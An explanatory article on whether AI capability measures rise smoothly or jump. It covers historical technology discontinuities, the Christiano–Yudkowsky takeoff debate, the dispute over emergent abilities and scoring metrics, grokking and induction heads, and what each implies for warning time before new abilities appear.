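# Sudden jumps and smooth trends in AI capability measures, and how much warning they give

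## What capability curves measure and what counts as warning

A capability metric is a number meant to show how able an AI model is, such as a test score, an index that pools many tests, or a measure of how well the model predicts text. Some of these numbers rise steadily for years, while others stay near the bottom of the scale and then jump. Developers and governments track them partly to decide when to prepare for abilities that could do harm. Sudden jumps make that decision harder because they may reflect a real change in the models or only a quirk of the test, and they may come before anyone had reason to prepare.

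Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. People compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage of correct answers.

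An ability can improve smoothly on one horizontal axis and jump on another. Researchers who study a single training run plot scores against training steps, the successive updates to the model. Those who compare models of different sizes usually plot them against computing power, the total arithmetic that went into training. Forecasters mostly want the calendar date. Suppose a score rises five points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and developers use the same amount for every model for two years and then a hundred times as much for the next. The new model falls exactly on the old line when plotted against computing power, but the score jumps ten points after two flat years when plotted by date. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the jump made by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, similarly looks much less pronounced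 when plotted against learning effort instead of date. A smooth trend of this kind helps a theorist more than a regulator, who has to work by the calendar and may not know how much computing power a developer is about to use.

### The size of a jump

A jump is a rise well above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is the amount of time the old trend would have needed to cover the difference:

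jump size = (observed score − score the trend predicted) ÷ (the trend's slope per year)

If a score has been rising ten points a year and a new model scores five points above the trend line, the jump equals six months of progress at that rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope. A single high result cannot show whether there has been a jump or a trend break.

Converting jumps into years of progress lets us compare metrics with different units, but the result depends on the trend fitted to the earlier points. Suppose a quantity stood at 50 two years ago, 100 last year, and 400 now. A forecaster who assumed a linear trend expected 150 and sees a jump of five years. A forecaster who assumed the quantity doubled every year expected 200 and sees a jump of one doubling, or one year. The formula also breaks down when the earlier trend was flat, because it divides by a slope close to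 zero and any progress looks like centuries' worth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside as uninteresting. Its example is a brand of scooter whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, applied this measure to the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends from about 21 areas, including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained one of more than a century. The researchers then judged case by case whether the earlier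 trend was clear enough to rule out the jump as a plausible continuation of it. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that passed this test and also exceeded a century, and ten events account for all of these jumps.

That 32% is a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a less thorough check of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that closer study would confirm about four of them, or 8%, and suspected that even this was too high.

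How far a jump is ahead of trend can depend heavily on the trend line chosen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The ship was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches a fixed date, and the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

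Some of the jumps happened when gradual improvement passed a threshold built into the metric. Aircraft gained speed and range from 1903 on, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Grace also noticed that jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

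The study covered little AI. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that the point Grace singled out was only four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend, but that trend covered only two years. A threshold of ten years is also far too high for a field where many of the metrics are less than ten years old. The study's way of measuring applies to AI more than its base rate does.

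### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long argued about whether AI will progress smoothly, like most technologies, or in jumps, like a minority of them. Christiano helped develop the training of models from human feedback, and Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI. The fullest record of their argument is a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that started from an essay Christiano published in 2018.

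Christiano expects gradual progress, with people putting each advance to use before the next one builds on it. As a testable version of this claim, he predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His argument is mostly about incentives. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be extremely valuable. So if someone can raise the money to build the world-changing system, someone else would have found it worthwhile to raise half as much six months earlier to build a very powerful one. Progress can still become extremely fast on this view. Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. But progress still passes through intermediate stages that people can see.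 Christiano grants that one well-funded team can leap ahead in an area where few others have spent much, and thinks this partly explains DeepMind's results in Go. He does not expect this to remain possible once the whole industry is investing heavily in the same goal.

Yudkowsky expects erratic progress with sudden jumps. He accepts that precursors exist, but thinks a precursor with 95% of the technology doesn't have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. His other favourite example is the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions, and the outcome depends on the factor by which the number of neutrons grows from one generation to the next. Over ten thousand generations,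 a factor of 0.999 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies them about 22,000 times. Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical reactor preceded the critical one by only an hour. He thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

Christiano has a decent reply to the argument about chimpanzees. He says natural selection never favoured building reactors or doing science, so it left those abilities undeveloped in chimpanzees, whereas AI developers will push for usefulness at every stage. AI Impacts makes much the same objection. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small change to a narrow mind can produce a very general one, and that AI developers may find such a change too.

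Much of this disagreement is about which curve to look at. When Christiano proposed measuring the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of output for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "a cool thing to measure" with no obvious bearing on anything important. The historical record gives Christiano some support. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend among features of products, such as the size of ships, and only 0.7 among all other metrics. Measures close to an activity's main purpose also jumped less than incidental features, which is roughly what one would expect if heavy investment makes progress smoother. Nuclear weapons are an exception, with thousands of times the explosive power of earlier materials for the same weight, though AI Impacts found no clear jump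 in explosive power per dollar.

Neither man is certain. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. They did find one bet to make, on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gives AI a 16% chance of success, and Christiano gives 4% for a version that requires solving the hardest problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level in 2025. This supports Yudkowsky's view only modestly, because a gold medal does not require solving the hardest problem, both men had thought success unlikely, and an ability can arrive early without arriving suddenly.

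### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A few months later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described a pattern that both men could find support in. A model's overall loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and size in the right proportions. The curve is a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and it holds over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. Particular abilities improve less predictably. A family of Google models for writing computer programs improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size. Then, between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters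 all scored below 30% on a broad test of knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The Gopher example is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it looks, because those sizes differ by a factor of more than forty and a steady climb between them would give the same scores.

Overall loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears suddenly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season. As a hypothetical example, if one token in ten thousand depends on some skill, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 as it acquires the skill, the overall loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too little to notice on the loss curve. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss quite precisely, and spend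 a great deal of money based on that prediction, without knowing what the model will be able to do. Researchers separately dispute how often such "emergent" abilities are real and how often the scoring creates them.

### Warning time

To work out how much warning people had, we need three dates: when the evidence justified preparing for an ability, when a model first had it, and when outsiders learned of it. A group's warning time runs from when it has that evidence to when a model has the ability. Suppose a developer's tests in March give good reason to prepare, a model acquires the ability in September, and the public learns of both in December. The developer had six months of warning. The public had no evidence until three months after the model acquired the ability, so its warning time was minus three months.

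Developers, too, can end up with negative warning time. Ganguli and colleagues point out that even after training a model, its developers may not know most of what it can do, because some abilities stay hidden until someone happens to type the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any topic. This case was harmless, and it shows only that discovery can lag behind ability. If the ability were dangerous, the same lag would mean that people started preparing after the model already had it.

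The date for the evidence takes the most judgment of the three. It depends on how bad the ability would be and how much preparation costs, and hindsight makes it look earlier than it was. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, advanced the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic by about 500 years of progress. Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted it. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, so it has to reach something like 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, and rocket speeds were visibly rising faster than those of planes. The length of the warning therefore can't be inferred from the size of the jump. The missile's jump of five centuries may have come with usable notice, while Yudkowsky's reactor went through its last subcritical stage in an hour.

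A model can have an ability months before people can use it. OpenAI's gold-medal model at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was experimental, and OpenAI said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Dating the ability from a public release would have put it at least several months too late.

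## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained them to predict text, with no specific training in arithmetic, then tested them with few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples followed by a new problem. Most of the models could hardly add three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of later research by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the model with 6.7 billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

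*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that even the largest model's accuracy at addition fell as the numbers got longer, from 100% with two digits to 80.4% with three, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five. With no solved examples in the prompt, its three-digit score fell to 34.2%.

The ability to add is not dangerous, but if a dangerous ability could appear in the same way, safety tests on one model would give little warning of what the next one could do.

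### The definition and the evidence for it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like this one. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of score against size, the score stays close to what random guessing would give until the models reach some critical size, and then it rises well above that level. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the rise. These are some of the thresholds they report, with the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training each model:

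| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that tempt models into common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
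| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training in writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Experts can misread a flat curve, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and that a model of similar size that read text in both directions might do better. Google then got above-chance scores without that design change by scaling its PaLM model from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion.

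The thresholds are much less fixed than they look in the table. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many different researchers, GPT-3's scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's did so at 68 billion and with about five times the computing power. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. In the most extreme case, the last row of the table, a model about four thousand times smaller than GPT-3 benefited from writing out its working on much longer sums. A parameter threshold therefore applies only to one family of models, trained and prompted in one way.

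Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, and they conceded that it "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answers kept improving with size even while its scores stayed at chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because multiple-choice tests also showed jumps without requiring long answers, and on three tasks the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. They also couldn't tell from the improving loss at what model size a score would rise sharply.

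### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the point about scoring into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

The argument starts from the smooth fall of loss with size. Suppose the loss per token on some task follows a power law in the number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

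loss = (N/c)^α

Since loss is a negative logarithm of probability, the probability p of getting one token right is:

p = e^(−loss)

This also rises smoothly with size. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the scorer accepts it only if every token is right. If the tokens are right or wrong independently of one another, then:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A scorer could instead count the mistakes. Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and it is roughly L × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

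| Probability of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls linearly, but accuracy hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. When p is 0.5, one more percentage point of p adds about a third of a point to accuracy, and when p is 0.9 it adds more than three points. Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with p of 0.2 would get one answer in 3,125 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions and appear to have no ability.

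GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this account quite well. If each digit is one token and each answer is three digits long, which is only roughly true, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% mean that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Model size doubled between the first two scores and grew thirteenfold between the second and third. The share of correct digits therefore rose by more than 20 percentage points per doubling in the first interval and by about 13 in the second. By this measure, the models were improving fastest while the exact-match score was still below 10%.

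Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family. They collected answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from the four model sizes that OpenAI then offered to the public. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions to measure very low scores, and found that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

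They could not query most of the other models in the debate, so they used published BIG-Bench results. If jumps were a property of the models, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a model one point if the option it gave the highest probability is correct and none otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA showed jumps under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options.

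They then deliberately produced emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below some cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Models that classified handwritten characters gave the same result when they earned a point only for getting several in a row right. These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps came about that way.

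Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors are more careful in the paper. They claim only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they say explicitly that language models may still have emergent ones.

### Which objections succeed

People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one token off by edit distance, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the extra test data did not remove the jump, and that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted those results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Both points are correct, and they matter to anyone who wants to know when a model becomes useful or dangerous.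 But neither refutes the claim about prediction, because a forecaster who can see p rising can foresee the jump in accuracy.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker than the word "predictable" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and Berti and colleagues object that they judged the fit by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. The automated part of the BIG-Bench survey also used a strict cutoff. It divided the total rise in a score by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, and counted a case as emergent only if the result was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, so their improvement would not count as emergent. The 92% figure does not depend on this cutoff, because it comes from Wei's own list.

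The formula is only approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, tokens are not really independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on long additions, shows why. Accuracy still dropped as the numbers grew, and failures to carry and misaligned digits explained 63% of GPT-5's mistakes and 88% of Claude's. A misalignment can spoil several digits at once. When errors cluster like this, exact-match accuracy is higher than p^L for the same average p. If all the digits are right or wrong together, accuracy equals p and the scoring adds no jump.

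GPT-3's accuracy per digit also fell as sums got longer. If it had kept the 93% per digit that its three-digit score implies, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit ones. It actually scored 25.5% and 9.3%. Exact-match scoring therefore explains only part of the fall between three digits and five, and anyone who used per-digit accuracy on short sums to predict scores on longer ones would have badly overestimated them.

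Results on partial-credit metrics are weaker evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues than Wei and colleagues thought. One of these metrics, BLEU, compares a translation with a reference by counting matching runs of one to four words and multiplying the results. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE, another of these metrics, can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. Berti and colleagues therefore give too much weight to a jump in BLEU on French-to-English translation, which they cite as a sign of true emergence.

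Multiple-choice tests are a bigger problem for the mirage account. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that the Brier score can improve smoothly without the model learning anything about the questions. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and a model that always puts 25% on every option gets 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question. The score can therefore fall smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just because a model becomes less overconfident.

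Du and colleagues suspect that this happened in the LaMDA results. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beat the Brier score of a random guesser on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. This reading isn't conclusive, because it depends on a guess about how the plotted scores were normalised. But the loss on correct answers has a similar weakness, which Wei and colleagues had already noticed. On their multiple-choice tasks, as models grew, the loss at first fell on both the right and the wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the size where the scores rose sharply.

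### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. At the same loss, the probability of the correct option on the two exams began to rise and the Brier score dropped below 0.75. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower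 loss.

This is good evidence that some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. But scores stay flat until the loss reaches 2.2 and then climb gradually, which is closer to a trend break than to a jump. It can look like a jump when a developer trains only a few sizes and the next one is well past that point.

Later experiments partly support the link between loss and ability. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models to pick up a sequence they had seen earlier in the prompt, and found that the skill appeared at almost the same loss in models of every size, except the smallest on one version of the task. But Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which the link did not hold. The researchers adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Basque with and without some English text in the training data. Both versions ended up almost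 equally good at predicting Basque, but the one trained with English gained eight points on Basque tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. The model trained without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which did not show up in its loss on Basque text. Du and colleagues also warn that the figure of 2.2 depends on their training text and on how they split it into tokens, so another developer can't simply apply it to their own model.

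### Jumps in the loss itself

Some research challenges the assumption that the underlying loss is smooth. In work described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mix, models memorised almost nothing about these people, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold they learned the facts, and their loss on the biographies also changed abruptly. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the overall loss most, so it does not learn a rare topic until it has learned the patterns that reduce the loss more. No choice of scoring rule can remove a jump of this kind. One would also expect such jumps if overall loss averages over many separate skills, as Ganguli and colleagues suggested.

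Random variation between training runs can also make a curve jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size on counting and on a form of addition, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that failed. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, while the typical result changed abruptly. In a second experiment, with 80 training runs on small language models from the Qwen family, the runs still formed separate groups when scored with a continuous metric. A developer that trains its largest model only once gets a single draw from such a distribution, so even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the model will succeed.

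Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in more than 5,000 public leaderboard entries. Despite the large sample, this is limited support for smooth progress, because mixing many model families would blur thresholds that occur at different sizes in each family.

Recent reviews differ in emphasis. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises Schaeffer and colleagues' result as showing that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, partly because researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. The second conclusion fits the evidence better. Schaeffer and colleagues are largely right about arithmetic and other tasks with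 long exact answers. But they have not shown that the multiple-choice thresholds come from scoring, and the biographies are a clear counterexample to any claim that all jumps do.

### What a forecaster could have foreseen

OpenAI published the scores for all eight sizes of GPT-3 in the same paper, so outsiders could not use the smaller models' scores to forecast the largest model's. Their warning time for three-digit addition was negative, because the largest model could already do it when they first saw any of the scores. A researcher inside OpenAI who had tested only the smaller models could have made a forecast, but it would have depended heavily on the metric.

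If this researcher had exact-match scores only for models up to 6.7 billion parameters, they would have seen scores close to zero and had little reason to expect improvement. Adding the 13-billion-parameter model gives two usable points, 1% at 6.7 billion and 8% at 13 billion. A straight line through them, with size on a logarithmic axis, predicts about 35% at 175 billion parameters, less than half the real score.

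Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts GPT-3's accuracy much better from the same two numbers. If accuracy is p^L and the loss per token follows a power law in model size, then the negative logarithm of accuracy does too, whatever the length of the answer. That negative logarithm was 4.61 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 2.53 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Extending the trend to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, or an accuracy of 79%, close to the 80% that GPT-3 scored.

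The match is partly luck. The calculation uses only two points, and rounding in the published scores alone could put the forecast anywhere between about 68% and 88%. It also applies a formula published three years after GPT-3 to a task on which scores were already known to have jumped. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which researchers fit a curve to the smaller models' confidence, predict the size at which the score will rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the result. Developers later forecast benchmark scores in advance, with mixed success. Still, the exact-match scores contained enough information for a decent forecast of three-digit addition, though the obvious way of plotting them made this hard to see.

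For four- and five-digit sums, the smaller models' exact scores would have been too low to measure without very large tests. Counting wrong digits would have shown progress much earlier. Forecasting fully correct answers from that count requires some idea of how errors cluster, so the forecast would have been rough, but good enough to justify testing the next model.

On MMLU, better scoring would have helped much less. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, and all of them stayed near chance. The probability of the correct option was also flat before the threshold in their experiments, and a falling Brier score would have been a false sign of progress. Grouping the questions by difficulty might have helped. Wu and Lo (2024), as described by Berti and colleagues, found that as models grow, their scores on hard questions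 first get worse while their scores on easy questions improve, so the average stays flat until both trends reverse. But Wu and Lo found this pattern using models that had already passed the threshold.

In 2020, forecasters could predict pretraining loss better than any other quantity, but nobody yet knew which loss values mattered for which abilities. This can be learned only after some model has crossed the threshold. After that, developers other than the first can get real warning if they train on similar text and can predict when their own models will reach the same loss. All of these methods also require someone to have chosen the task, because forecasters can extrapolate only the scores that someone has collected.

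## Grokking and induction heads: sudden learning within one training run

Scoring can make a smooth improvement look like a jump, but sometimes the network itself changes abruptly. Researchers study this by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a single training run and testing each copy. The two best-documented cases are grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts solving problems it has not seen, and induction heads, which form early in the training of almost every language model.

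### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, the only numbers are 0 to 96 and larger results wrap around, so 90 + 10 gives 3. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the division table modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The transformer had only about 400,000 parameters. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes before 6.

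The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. For most of that time, its loss on the unseen half got worse. Most people watching the run would have concluded the network had memorised its examples, and would have stopped the run.

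The delay is more striking than the speed of the rise. The best-known graph of this run makes the rise look steep because its horizontal axis is logarithmic, but the rise may have taken several times as many steps as the flat stretch before it.

Grokking also needs fairly special conditions. It was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. On a table of permutations, when about 25% to 30% of the entries were used for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples tended to rise together.

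Language models train on far more varied text and see little of it repeatedly, so it isn't obvious that they grok. To look for something similar, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, sorted pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared in the training text. Across five grammatical phenomena, the models generalised to unseen phrases only after a delay. This is a reasonable analogue of grokking, although delayed generalisation isn't necessarily sudden.

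### Inside a network that grokked

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, to add modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They also used weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

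The network does addition by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a as an angle of 2πka/113. It combines the angles for a and b using the trigonometric identities taught in school, and then computes this for every possible answer c:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer. A single frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score very close to 1. An answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 with k = 14, but −0.99 with k = 35. The network adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high at all five.

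Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. These results are much better evidence than a resemblance between the network's activity and a sine wave.

They then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, which are internal quantities that change before the test score does. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The measures divide training into three phases:

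| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a group of parts in a network that together carry out a computation. Here the circuit for addition grew for 8,000 epochs while the test loss hardly moved. It solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers, and the test score changes only then. Later work supports this account. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising.

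### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues sequences that have appeared before. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches another "Mrs", the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. This normally takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first adds to each token a record of the token before it, and the induction head then uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs".

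Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

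Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions of the last part of "the Dursleys" got much better, while predictions of "Mrs Potter" got worse because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Loss falls even when predictions improve only partially, so a strict scoring rule can't explain this jump.

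Experiments on small models provide good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. One-layer transformers can't normally form these heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers modified the attention mechanism so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

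For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence linking induction heads to the improvement in in-context learning, in some cases from about 15 checkpoints. They admit that something more general, such as learning to combine layers, might have produced both. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later attributed learning from solved examples to a different set of heads. It is well established that induction heads form suddenly, but much less certain that they account for most in-context learning in large models.

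Anyone who compared only finished models would have missed the sudden change. Every model with at least two layers went through it, and in the large ones it was over within the first 1% or 2% of training. Afterwards, the score was about the same regardless of model size.

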